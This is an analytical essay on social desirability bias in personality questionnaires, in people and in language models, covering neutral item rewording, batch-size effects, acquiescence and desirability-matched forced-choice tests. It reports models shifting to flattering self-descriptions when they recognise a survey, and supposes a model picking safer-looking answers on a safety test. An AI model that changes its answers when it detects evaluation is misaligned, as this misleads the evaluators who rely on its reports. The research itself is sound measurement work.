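| Trait | Core self-evaluation, neutral | Core self-evaluation, BFI-2 | Life satisfaction, neutral | Life satisfaction, BFI-2 |
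|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .11 | .56 | .27 | .57 |
| Agreeableness | .03 | .38 | .11 | .43 |
| Conscientiousness | .47 | .62 | .36 | .48 |
| Emotional stability | .75 | .83 | .63 | .72 |
| Openness | .06 | .19 | .13 | .16 |

Every BFI-2 trait seems to be associated with self-esteem and life satisfaction. When the items are worded neutrally, these associations are mostly limited to emotional stability and conscientiousness, plus extraversion for life satisfaction. Bäckström and Björklund had predicted roughly this pattern and regard it as better discriminant validity.

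The researchers' interpretation depends on the true relations. If agreeable people really are more satisfied with life, because others treat them well, then the fall in the correlation from .43 to .11 may be a loss of accuracy. Comparing one self-report with another can't settle this. The researchers also estimated an evaluative factor from the standard questionnaires and removed it statistically, which lowered the BFI-2 correlation for agreeableness to .20. That supports the idea that evaluation produced much of the original correlation, but it doesn't establish that the evaluation was false.

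### Does rewording change the description?

"Only pleased if" is a stronger claim than "like". Someone who enjoys a tidy desk but can work at a messy one should agree with "Like order" and disagree with the new version. The average answer would then move towards the midpoint even if both statements sounded equally good. The rewording has changed both t and d in the formula, and a change in popularity could come from either or both.

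Rewording an item to make a stronger claim does limited damage if it lowers everyone's answer by a similar amount, because people keep their order on the trait. Changing the kind of behaviour the item describes is more serious. "Avoid contact with others" is about keeping away from people, while "Feel at ease even with being alone" is about comfort in solitude, which plenty of sociable people have. Needing to help others also differs from loving to help them, since the need may come from anxiety about being disliked.

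There is some evidence that items keep their descriptive content when reworded. In *Five-factor inventories have a major higher order factor related to social desirability*, Bäckström, Björklund and Lindén (2009) compared people's answers to original and neutral items. People low in desirable responding answered the two versions similarly, while people high in it changed their answers considerably more. The formula predicts this if rewording changes d but not t. If the new items had described much more extreme behaviour, Jill Fair's answers should have changed too.

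That evidence is incomplete, because people who score high on scales of desirable responding may really be tidier or kinder than others. A high scorer who is very tidy might give 5 to "Like order" and 3 to the stronger version, while a moderately tidy person gives 3 to the first and has less room to go lower on the second. The difference in what the items describe could then produce some of the same pattern.

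Correlations between the old and new scales are a more direct check, and they vary by trait. The students' scales correlated between .60 and .84 with the originals, and four of the five correlations exceed .9 after correction for unreliability. The later English questionnaire correlated with the BFI-2 at .88 for emotional stability, .82 for conscientiousness, .77 for openness and .67 for agreeableness, but only .45 for extraversion. The BFI-2's extraversion scale correlated slightly more with neutral emotional stability (.50) than with neutral extraversion. Evaluation explains part of this, but controlling for the evaluative factor raised the extraversion correlation only to .47. The two extraversion scales seem to describe partly different behaviour. The Swedish extraversion scale correlated at .69 with another standard scale and at .83 after the same control, so the problem may lie in the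 English items.

The neutral agreeableness scale may have a different problem. In a Swedish sample, self-esteem correlated .20 with a standard agreeableness scale and −.18 with the neutral one. The rewritten items about cooperation sounded somewhat undesirable, so people who favour good-sounding answers may have scored too low. Alternatively, the rewriting may have made the items describe neediness as well as kindness.

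Good reliability and a clear five-factor structure do not rule out such changes. *Can't Make it Better nor Worse* compared versions of a questionnaire, including one with items that deliberately broke the rules of good item writing. The usual statistics, including reliability and model fit, hardly differed. Judges would have to rate separately what behaviour each version implies, as with four-term sets.

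Another objection is that neutral items may be poor at identifying people at the extremes of a trait. Bäckström and Björklund reply that rewording has not reduced the spread of answers, and that averages near the midpoint leave room for both higher and lower scores. This answers the concern about range, but a wide spread doesn't show whether the highest scorers are extreme on the trait the items are meant to measure.

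### Distortion or substance?

Some psychologists think the desirability in self-reports is distortion that researchers should remove. Others think it reflects real differences, because some people do behave better than others and say so when asked. The second view rests largely on the finding that correcting self-reports for desirable responding often makes them agree less with other people's ratings.

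McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, compared the self-ratings of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses. When they adjusted the self-ratings using two scales of desirable responding, agreement fell in most cases. They concluded that the scales mainly measure real traits, especially emotional stability. Such an adjustment penalises a calm person for honestly reporting that little upsets them.

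Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues (2019), in *Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings*, question the use of spouses as the standard. If both partners favour good-sounding answers, their ratings will agree more. Removing this habit from the self-ratings could lower the agreement while making the self-ratings more accurate. They repeated the study with 70 couples in Iceland and also measured desirable responding in the spouse who did the rating. Both self-ratings and spouse ratings were susceptible to desirable responding. The sample was small, and well-behaved people may marry each other, which would produce some of the same correlations without any distortion. Still, the result weakens the argument that lower agreement must mean lower accuracy.

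Rewording items in neutral language subtracts nothing from the score, unlike the older corrections, and it did not make predictions worse in the comparison by Bäckström and colleagues. McCrae and Costa's finding is therefore a good reason to distrust corrections applied after people have answered, but a weaker reason to keep flattering items.

Ratings by other people are further evidence of distortion. If the general factor reflected visible goodness, people who scored high on it should also get high scores from their peers. In 2014 Bäckström and Björklund found an evaluative factor in both self-ratings and peer ratings, but the two factors did not correlate. Bäckström, in *Value Neutral Items Increase the Theoretical Relevance and Practical Usefulness*, adds that people who rate themselves high on the factor also tend to rate others high on it. The factor therefore seems to reflect a habit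 of rating generously more than a trait of the person rated.

The same 2014 research also produced evidence that evaluative scores reflect something real about people. Those with higher scores received better job-performance ratings from their superiors, even after controlling for the Big Five. They may have worked better, or their confidence may have impressed their superiors. But Bäckström and Björklund cite a meta-analysis by Connelly and Chang in which desirable responding was associated with worse performance when personality was held constant.

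Mental health questionnaires also produce a general factor, with some people reporting more problems of every kind. The evidence that this factor reflects real differences between people is clearer than for the Big Five. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* cites an average correlation of .54 between reports by children, parents and teachers on the total number of a child's problems. Some of this agreement could come from shared opinion, but it is much harder to explain by each rater's own habits. The agreement does not show that the general factor in Big Five self-ratings is equally real, because problems such as constant distress may be easier for others to notice than an overall level of virtue.

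The experiment in which the general factor disappeared and returned shows that a questionnaire needs evaluative wording to produce the factor. This result is compatible with the factor being either distortion or a real difference between people, because rewording an item can also change which trait it measures. A person who is reliable, kind and calm might no longer score higher when "I keep my promises" becomes "I keep a promise even when it no longer makes sense". On balance, the peer ratings suggest that distortion is the larger part of the factor in ordinary self-reports, but the job ratings are a reason not to treat all of it as error.

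Like Saucier and colleagues, Bäckström and Björklund suggest measuring evaluation separately when it matters to the researcher. They acknowledge that respondents can still present themselves strategically on neutral items. The group collected data on whether neutral questionnaires resist deliberate faking, but Bäckström says the data gave no clear results. Translation is also difficult because a statement that sounds neutral in one culture may be praise in another, so the researchers advise recalibrating the items for each population.

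## Ordinary questionnaires given to language models

Researchers usually give language models standard human questionnaires without removing the flattering wording. The scores show how much desirability can affect a test when nobody controls for it.

### More questions, better scores

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. They divided the items into batches and opened a new session for each batch, so a model could see only the questions in that batch. GPT-4's scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, depended heavily on the size of the batch:

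| Trait | One question at a time | 20 questions at a time | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

Neuroticism is the opposite of emotional stability, so all five scores moved in the desirable direction. A human standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among people. The average change of 1.20 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

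When GPT-4 had more questions to go on, all five scores moved by similar amounts, between 0.73 and 0.96 points. In the formula rating = t + b × d, this looks like a rise in b, the tendency towards desirable answers, on items of similar desirability. More decisive answering alone would not explain the change, because it would have pushed scores further from the midpoint of 3 and left extraversion, which started at the midpoint, where it was.

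The researchers think the models adjust their answers when the questions look like an evaluation. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one question, telling it that it was taking such a survey shifted its scores about as much as showing it five questions did. The shift therefore doesn't require a model to see its own earlier answers. A more modest explanation is that a model that recognises a personality survey produces text like the completed surveys in its training text, which may well be flattering.

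All eight models shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. Going from one question to ten shifted Llama 2 by 0.18 human standard deviations, Claude 3 Opus by 0.62, Llama 3 by 0.98 and GPT-4 by 1.06. Larger and newer models tended to shift more, though all these models are now old.

Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which counts against the idea that the models were reciting memorised answers. Changing the order of the questions or the randomness of the output also had little effect. Reverse-keying every item by adding negations reduced GPT-4's average shift from 0.81 points to 0.38. Acquiescence can't explain the remaining shift, because agreeing with reverse-keyed items lowers scores on desirable traits.

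Acquiescence does not explain the reduction very well either. With every item forward-keyed, the shift was 0.76 points. The standard questionnaire mixes forward- and reverse-keyed items, so its shift should have been between 0.38 and 0.76, but it was slightly above 0.76. The negated wording may have weakened the effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Salecha and colleagues suggested that less evaluative items might also help, but they did not test any.

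### 244 models with similar scores

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *LLMs Aren't Human* and found that most studies report high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and low neuroticism. Results for extraversion are mixed. They suggest that the models may be alike because their developers use similar safety rules and instructions, and ask whose values this profile reflects.

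In a later and much larger test, *Personality Without Persons?* (2026), Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues first examined five Big Five questionnaires for content validity, meaning how well the items fit what they are meant to measure. Items adapted for language models could reach an acceptable standard, but the original human items did not. The group then gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and found that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in scores.

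If scores had an overall standard deviation of 1 point, the standard deviation between models would be about 0.17, and two models picked at random would differ by about 0.2 points on average. Most of the variation a developer saw when comparing two models on such a test would come from something other than the difference between them.

Small differences between models can still be consistent. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports reproducible, model-specific profiles in nine models that repeatedly took seven questionnaires in two languages. It also reports a common structure, which its authors consider compatible with shared pressures from post-training. But two models that differ only in b would also get different scores every time.

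### How evaluation merges traits

In the study of 244 models, four of the Big Five traits merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. By comparison, the average correlation between the five scales was .27 when Bäckström and Björklund gave people ordinary items.

A simplified calculation shows how evaluation could cause this. Suppose a model's score on each trait is the sum of two parts. The description part, D, is independent from one trait to the next, while the evaluation part, E, is the same for every trait. If neuroticism is among the traits, the researcher first reverses its score so that higher is better. Two trait scores then have only E in common, so their covariance is Var(E), the variance of E across models. Each score has a total variance of Var(D) + Var(E). Dividing the first by the second gives the correlation:

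r = Var(E) / (Var(D) + Var(E))

If Var(E) is 4 and Var(D) is 1, the correlation is .80, even though the descriptions are unrelated. A correlation of .92 requires Var(E) to be 11.5 times Var(D). The human correlation of .27 requires Var(E) to be only about 0.4 times Var(D).

This illustration also suggests that little descriptive content might remain. At a correlation of .92, D accounts for 8 per cent of the variance between models. If the same share applies to the 3 per cent above, distinct descriptive content makes up about a quarter of 1 per cent of the total variance in scores. On the assumed scale, two random models would differ by about 0.05 points in the descriptive content of a single trait.

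The calculation assumes that E is purely evaluative, which the correlation cannot establish. Anything that raises or lowers all of a model's scores together would have the same effect. If some models really were kinder, more careful and calmer than others, E would include that difference too.

### Other reasons for traits to merge

One alternative is agreement bias. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared three models with about a million people on a 50-item questionnaire. After reverse-scoring, they subtracted the average for reverse-keyed items from the average for forward-keyed ones. A consistent respondent gets about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each scored 1.5, because the models agreed both that they were extraverted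 and that they were introverted.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested for the same problem in 56 post-trained models and 20,993 people. They compared each respondent's average answer to forward-keyed items with the average answer to reverse-keyed items, this time without reverse-scoring. Across respondents, the two averages should be negatively correlated if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positively correlated if they differ mainly in which end of the scale they favour.

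Across the five traits, the correlations between these averages ranged from −.69 to −.82 in people and from +.61 to +.81 in models. Under the researchers' assumptions, the share of the variation due to favouring one end of the scale is (1 + correlation) / 2. For neuroticism, the correlation was +.68 in models, which gives a share of 84 per cent, and −.82 in people, which gives 9 per cent. Across all five traits, the share was 81 to 90 per cent in models and 9 to 16 per cent in people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but all the model correlations remained positive when these models were excluded.

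Some models leaned towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so this bias includes disagreement as well as agreement. Either lean would make separate traits look like one on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items. Neuroticism scores help distinguish the lean from a preference for good-sounding answers. A model that favours high numbers scores high on both agreeableness and neuroticism, while one that favours good-sounding answers scores high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism. Using equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items cancels the lean but not the preference for good-sounding answers.

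Meyer and colleagues point out that desirability would appear in their trait component, since it pushes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers in opposite directions. Together, desirability and real traits therefore account for at most 10 to 19 per cent of the variation between models. This seems to conflict with the idea that models differ mainly in how desirably they answer. It also seems to conflict with the flattering profile, because most of the 56 models were near the midpoint on every trait.

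Differences in procedure may explain some of the conflict. For this analysis, Meyer and colleagues presented each item in a new session, and GPT-4's scores were also fairly close to the midpoint when it saw one question at a time. Most of their models were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the ten commercial models showed less of the bias. A preference for desirable answers that all models share equally would also not show up in an analysis of the differences between them.

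Poorly fitting items are another possible cause. "I like to go to parties" describes nothing that a chatbot does, so models have little basis for differing in their answers. In the formula, such items reduce Var(D). If Var(D) and Var(E) are both 1, the correlation is .50. If replacing good items with poor ones cuts Var(D) to 0.25, the correlation rises to .80 even though Var(E) is unchanged.

The mix of models in a sample can also make traits correlate. Suppose half are base models and half are post-trained models, which score 1 point higher on average on both agreeableness and openness. Even if the two traits are uncorrelated within each half, where each has a standard deviation of 0.5, they will correlate at .50 in the whole sample. Part of the merging of traits could therefore reflect a single difference in training.

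### Before and after post-training

Zierahn and colleagues report that post-trained models had systematically more desirable Big Five scores than their base versions. Earlier, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found the same for two openly available models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, whose post-trained versions scored higher on the four favourable traits and lower on neuroticism.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found a less uniform change. The post-trained models rated themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, but extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. If post-training only added a preference for good-sounding answers, conscientiousness should have risen too, since it is clearly a desirable trait. But six pairs is a small sample, and the analysis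 assessed each trait with the others held constant, so it could have missed a rise that conscientiousness shared with openness.

The same models answered a questionnaire on self-regulation, which covers self-control and pursuing goals. In the base models, self-regulation was reliably associated only with conscientiousness and agreeableness. In the post-trained models, it rose with all four favourable traits and fell with neuroticism. Han and colleagues interpret this as a more coherent set of traits that mostly resembles the human pattern. But a larger E would also make all the favourable scores correlate with each other, and human scores contain an evaluative part too. Base models also answered less consistently from run to run. Random variation weakens correlations, so post-training may have strengthened them partly by making the answers more consistent.

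### Flattering answers or trained character?

A desirable profile could be a false self-description or an accurate description of the character that post-training produced. Researchers debating the same question about people rely partly on ratings by spouses and peers, but these questionnaire scores include no such ratings.

There is one reason to be less suspicious of favourable self-ratings from models than from people. If 80 per cent of people say they are kinder than the typical person, many of them must be wrong. But every model in a sample could be more agreeable than the typical person, because developers train assistants to be patient and helpful. A chatbot that disagrees with "I get angry easily" may be describing its output accurately.

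The effect of batch size is the best counterevidence. GPT-4 scored more than a standard deviation higher on conscientiousness when it answered 20 questions together than when it answered them one at a time, which should not happen if its character is settled. At least one of the two sets of scores must therefore be a poor guide to its usual conduct, but the experiment does not show which. The single-question answers look more modest, but they are near the midpoint and may be noncommittal rather than accurate.

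Models also give unusually tidy answers when they are not describing themselves. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires as particular Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of real respondents. The models' answers varied less than the employees' and were too coherent. They produced a significant effect on four of seven indirect paths between scales where the human data showed none. The models' own character is unlikely to explain this, since they were answering as someone else. A general habit of answering questionnaires consistently would explain it better, and could also affect self-ratings.

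For other items, a favorable answer neither accurately reports good conduct nor hides bad conduct. A model that disagrees with "I leave my belongings around" gets a higher score for conscientiousness, although it has no belongings.

In the Stanford HAI interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Johannes Eichstaedt, one of Salecha's co-authors, attributes the shift to patterns in the training text and to training on human feedback. Salecha thinks it is hard to trace to one phase of training. Even if human feedback were the whole cause, that would not show that only the models' self-descriptions had changed, because the feedback could also have changed how they treat users.

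Adding more flattering items would not help, because a higher rating after post-training could still come from a rise in either t or b. On a neutral item, only a rise in t would change the answer. Researchers would still have to check the model's behavior, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* attempts to do, because a model can also describe itself inaccurately in neutral words.

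## Choices between equally desirable statements

On an ordinary questionnaire, a respondent can agree with every flattering statement. A forced-choice questionnaire prevents this by asking which statement describes the respondent better, such as "Get chores done right away" or "Make friends easily". If the two sound equally good, wanting to impress gives the respondent no reason to prefer either. Psychologists use this format mainly in high-stakes tests, such as those for job applicants.

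Kensuke Okada, Yui Furukawa and Kyosuke Bunji adapted this format for language models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. Their Big Five questionnaire pairs equally desirable statements about different traits. The matched pairs are meant to keep desirability from affecting the answers, whereas a four-term set varies desirability to measure its effect.

### Building the pairs

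The researchers started with a public questionnaire of 100 statements and dropped two about voting, which depends on politics and eligibility as well as personality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had each rated the desirability of every statement 30 times, and the researchers used the average of the 60 ratings as the statement's score.

To compare these models with human judges, the researchers drew 100 adjectives at random from a published list of 500 with human ratings. Each model's ratings correlated .95 with the human averages. This agreement is close but leaves a typical error of about a third of a standard deviation. For the 60 statements in the final questionnaire, that would be about 0.9 points on the 1-to-9 scale, if the models judge statements as well as adjectives. People could easily rate two statements a point apart when the models rate them equally.

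An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs in two steps. It began by making the worst match as good as possible:

minimise m, where |s₁ − s₂| ≤ m for every selected pair

Here s₁ and s₂ are the desirability ratings of the two statements. The program then kept m at its minimum and minimised the sum of the squared gaps over all 30 pairs. Minimising only the average gap could have left one badly matched pair among 29 good ones. The program could use each statement only once and had to include each trait 12 times and each combination of two traits three times.

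The largest gap in the result is 0.18 points, and the average gap is 0.03. Four of the pairs are:

| Statement | Rating | Paired with | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get chores done right away (conscientiousness) | 8.07 | Make friends easily (extraversion) | 8.07 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (agreeableness) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (openness) | 7.62 |
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
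| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

The second pair has the largest gap, 0.18 before rounding. The last two pairs show a weakness of the rating scale. An average of 9.00 means that both models gave the highest possible rating every time, so the scale could not show that one statement was better than the other. The same problem occurs at the bottom of the scale. Many people would think it worse to cut others to pieces than to dislike oneself, since the first harms other people and the second mainly harms oneself. A model that shares this view could still pick the more respectable answer, even though the ratings are almost identical.

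### Scoring ratings and choices

The models responded to the same 60 statements in two formats. In the ordinary format, they rated each statement from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the other, they compared two statements on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate), with 4 meaning "about the same". Psychologists call the second format graded forced choice because the answer includes the strength of the preference.

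Okada and colleagues did not simply average the answers. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate a respondent's trait from the probability of each answer. For the ordinary ratings they chose the graded response model:

probability of answering k or higher = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × θ − κₖ))

θ is the respondent's score on the trait, on a scale where 0 is average and the standard deviation is 1. The strength a says how closely the statement reflects the trait, and it is negative for reverse-keyed statements. Each statement also has six thresholds, κ₂ to κ₇, one for each step up the scale. Suppose a is 1 and the threshold for answering 6 or higher is 0.5. A respondent with a θ of 1 has a 62 per cent chance of giving at least a 6, and one with a θ of −1 has an 18 per cent chance.

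Pairs need a different model. If each choice simply earned a point for its trait, every respondent would finish with 30 points in total and nobody could be high on all five traits. Comparing two people's scores on one trait would then make little sense. The Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, avoids counting points. It assumes that each statement appeals to the respondent with some strength and that the answer depends on the difference:

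signal = (a × θ of the right statement − a × θ of the left statement) / √2

The signal then replaces a × θ in the first formula, and each pair gets its own six thresholds. Dividing by √2 keeps the signal on a scale similar to a single rating's, because the difference between two independent quantities varies more than either one.

For example, a conscientious introvert with a θ of 1 on conscientiousness and −1 on extraversion might choose between "Get chores done right away" on the left and "Make friends easily" on the right. If both statements have a strength of 1, the signal is (−1 − 1) / √2, or about −1.4, which favours the chores. A careless extravert with the opposite scores gets a signal of about 1.4.

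### When desirability distorts the scores

Suppose each point of desirability adds 0.5 to a statement's appeal. "Accept people as they are", rated 8.75, then gains 1.875 over a neutral statement rated 5. In a matched pair, both statements gain, and only the difference between their gains affects the answer. Even in the pair with the largest gap in desirability, the more desirable statement gains only 0.09 over the other, or about 0.06 after dividing by √2.

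If a statement's desirability affected every respondent equally, it would not change the trait scores in either format. For example, if every respondent found "Accept people as they are" 1.875 more appealing because it sounds good, high answers would be common, and the scoring model would set that statement's thresholds 1.875 lower. Matching statements on desirability matters when the effect of desirability varies between instructions or between models.

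Suppose an instruction to make a good impression doubles the pull from 0.5 to 1 per point. The appeal of the ordinary statement then rises by a further 1.875. Okada and colleagues fitted one set of thresholds to all the models and both instructions, so the thresholds cannot account for a rise that occurs under only one instruction, and it shows up as a higher trait score instead. In the pair, the further rise is only 0.09 before the division. The same reasoning applies to two models that lean towards desirable answers to different degrees, which is the comparison developers would usually want to make.

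Statements matched on general desirability can still differ in how desirable they are in a particular situation. "Pay attention to details" and "Enjoy thinking about things" have nearly equal ratings, but an applicant for an accounting job would have reason to choose the first. Similarly, a model that recognises a safety test may choose whichever statement makes an assistant look safer, and ratings of what is desirable in an adult in general do not measure that.

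### Honest answers and good impressions

In December 2025 the researchers tested nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The nine included small models, such as GPT-5 nano, and the two that had rated desirability. Every model played the same 50 invented people. Each person was described in one sentence per Big Five trait, with words such as "a bit" or "extremely" to show how strongly the person had it. The researchers prompted the model to answer as that person would.

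Each persona answered both formats twice, once under an honest instruction to present itself as it really was and once under a fake-good instruction to give a really good impression. Everything else stayed the same, including question order. With 60 ratings and 30 pairs under each instruction, the design called for 81,000 answers.

For each model and trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the fake-good score for every persona. They then calculated an effect size:

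d = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

The sign of d is reversed for neuroticism, so a positive d always means a move in the desirable direction. If scores rise by 0.6 on average and the rises have a standard deviation of 0.4, d is 1.5.

Nine models and five traits give 45 shifts for each format. With ordinary ratings, all 45 were positive and statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but with matched pairs only 4 were significant. Okada and colleagues describe the shifts with ordinary ratings as similar in size to those of people told to fake their answers, although the human figures combine many questionnaires.

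The number of significant results doesn't show how large the shifts were, but the design allows a rough estimate. With 50 personas and this correction, d must reach about 0.5 to be significant. The researchers report that the 45 ordinary shifts were significant even at the stricter 1 per cent level, which requires a d of at least about 0.55. The 41 non-significant shifts on matched pairs could have any d below about 0.5. Many were close to zero, but some models still shifted noticeably. The researchers regard an average d of up to 0.2 as negligible and one above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the format. Switching from ratings to pairs typically lowered a model's d from above 0.5 to below it. Larger models were not consistently less affected by the instruction than smaller ones.

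Part of the drop could come from noise. Because d is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, a less precise test gives a smaller d for the same average shift. If imprecision doubled the standard deviation in the example above, d would fall from 1.5 to 0.75. The pairs provided half as many answers as the ratings, so they may well have been less precise. But lower precision alone is unlikely to have brought many of the shifts close to zero.

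Okada and colleagues also checked that the pairs still measured the assigned traits, since a test that gave everyone the same score couldn't be faked but would measure nothing. They correlated the scores under the honest instruction with the assigned profiles. The ratings often recovered the profiles better, but the average correlation for matched pairs was at least .50 for most models. The researchers therefore suggest ratings when a model has no reason to impress and the aim is to recover a prompted persona, and pairs for audits and comparisons where it might have one.

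The smaller number of answers may also explain part of this loss. Each trait appears in 12 ratings and 12 pairs, but each answer to a pair has to provide information about two traits. If errors are independent, halving the information would lower a correlation of .90 to about .83. The researchers suggest repeating the comparison with equal numbers of answers.

### Assigned personas and the models' own traits

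The experiment shows that matching paired statements for desirability makes it much harder for a model to improve a persona's scores when instructed to. It does not show how much the models themselves differ once desirability is equal. All nine played the same 50 personas and were judged on how well they reproduced the assigned profiles, so any difference between the models was a difference in how they played the personas. The design made sense for testing the questionnaire, because assigned traits are known in advance, unlike a model's own.

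The effect size also misses any lean towards desirable answers already present under the honest instruction. Suppose one model has a pull of 0.2 per point when told to be honest and 0.8 when told to impress, while another has pulls of 0.9 and 1 under the same instructions. The second model answers more flatteringly in both cases, but its shift is much smaller. The correlation with the assigned profiles would not reveal this lean either, because if a model raised every persona's conscientiousness by the same amount, the personas would keep their order and the correlation would not change.

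One earlier study, *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), did use forced choice to ask models about themselves. It arranged the statements of a 120-item questionnaire in blocks of three from different traits. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranked the statements in each block by how similar they were to the model's "nature as an AI".

Li and colleagues matched desirability much more loosely. The six models rated each statement from 1 to 10, and statements in the same block could differ by up to two points. At the 0.5 per point assumed earlier, the most desirable statement could gain one point over the least desirable one, about 11 times the largest gain in Okada and colleagues' pairs. Li and colleagues did not include a fake-good instruction, so their study cannot show whether the looser matching was good enough.

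They report that forced choice "better captures differences" between models across the five traits. Some of their evidence concerns differences between traits within a model. Conscientiousness and agreeableness were nearly equal on ordinary ratings, while conscientiousness was clearly higher on the rankings for most models. Their example of a difference between models goes against this claim, because GPT-3.5 Turbo stood out from the other five models on ordinary ratings but resembled them on the rankings.

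The two formats also differed in consistency:

| Model | Forced choice | Ordinary ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .824 | .333 |
| GLM-4 9B | .784 | .853 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .858 | .777 |
| GPT-4o | .923 | .733 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .901 | .668 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | .928 | .701 |

These columns are only partly comparable because they measure different kinds of consistency. For ratings, the index measures whether a model answers forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items consistently, which agreement bias can prevent. For forced choice, it measures whether a model ranks two statements the same way when their order on the page changes. Random rankings would score about .66 on the second index, so GLM-4's .784 is only modestly better than chance. The other models' high scores suggest that their preferences between statements were fairly stable. Li and colleagues acknowledge that statements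 such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training. They repeated such questions until the model gave a valid ranking, which may have affected the results.

Extraversion was low to moderate on the ratings and much lower on the rankings. Li and colleagues think the lower figure is more accurate because chatbots have no need for parties or friends. The scoring could also explain the difference. The statement a model ranks first earns 1 point, the second 0 and the third −1, with the signs reversed for reverse-keyed statements. In a block of three favourable statements, some good trait must lose a point. A model that was moderately sociable but even more careful and kind would keep losing points on extraversion.

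### When every good trait rises together

When pairs are matched as closely as these, Thurstonian scoring can do little to solve the problem it is meant to solve, which is that points must add up to a fixed total. This is an inference from the formulas, and the experiment did not test it directly.

Suppose a model improves on everything at once. Its agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion and openness all rise by 1, and its neuroticism falls by 1. If every statement has a strength of 1, the appeal of each favourable statement rises by 1 and the appeal of each unfavourable one falls by 1. The signal changes as follows:

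| Pair | Change in first statement | Change in second statement | Size of the change in signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two favourable: "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Two unfavourable: "Get back at others" and "Shirk my duties" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| One of each: "Respect others" and "Shirk my duties" | +1 | −1 | 1.4 |

The improvement shows only in pairs that combine a favourable statement with an unfavourable one, and the questionnaire has none. Sixteen of its pairs combine two favourable statements, and the other 14 combine two unfavourable ones. Matching statements by desirability almost inevitably excludes mixed pairs, because their ratings would differ by at least 1.47 points. The lowest desirability rating among statements about favourable traits is 6.45, and the highest among those about unfavourable traits is 4.98.

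The researchers required between 40 and 60 per cent of the pairs to combine a forward-keyed statement with a reverse-keyed one. Twelve pairs do, but all of them involve neuroticism, the only trait scored so that higher is worse. "Respect others" is forward-keyed and "Remain calm under pressure" is reverse-keyed for neuroticism, but both describe desirable behaviour. If the questionnaire measured emotional stability instead, the two statements in each of these pairs would be keyed in the same direction.

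In practice the statements differ in strength, so the choices contain some information about overall level. With strengths of 1 and 0.8, the general improvement changes the signal by 0.2 / √2, or 0.14, whereas an ordinary rating would change by 0.8 or 1. Such a small change is hard to detect from 30 answers. The scoring model also assumes in advance that each trait averages zero, so its estimate of overall level stays near zero when the answers contain little information about it.

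As a result, one model can be better than another on every trait and still give the same answers. In a hypothetical example with neuroticism reversed so that higher scores are always better, one model scores 2 on agreeableness and 1 on the other four traits, while another scores 1 on agreeableness and 0 on the rest. If the statements have equal strengths, both models would give the same answers to every pair. Given enough pairs, both would get estimates of about 0.8 for agreeableness and −0.2 for everything else, which preserve the differences between traits but not each model's overall level.

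A fake-good instruction mostly raises the overall height of a profile, which matched pairs barely measure. This affects how to interpret the drop from 45 significant shifts to 4. The insensitivity to height was an advantage in this experiment because the persona stayed the same, so any improvement had to be faked. But scores on the pairs would change just as little if a developer successfully trained a model to be kinder, more careful and calmer.

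The correlations with the assigned profiles do not rule this out, even though they were fairly high. Okada and colleagues drew the profiles so that favourable traits tended to occur together, as they do in people. With neuroticism reversed, the average correlation between two traits was .31. The share of variation that lies in the height of the profiles is then

(1 + 4 × .31) / 5 = .45

A test that measured shape perfectly but did not measure height at all would still correlate √(1 − .45), or about .74, with each assigned trait. Okada and colleagues classify any correlation above .70 as strong. A better check would average each persona's five estimated scores, with neuroticism reversed, and correlate the result with the average of the five assigned scores, also with neuroticism reversed. They have shared their data and code, so others could run this check.

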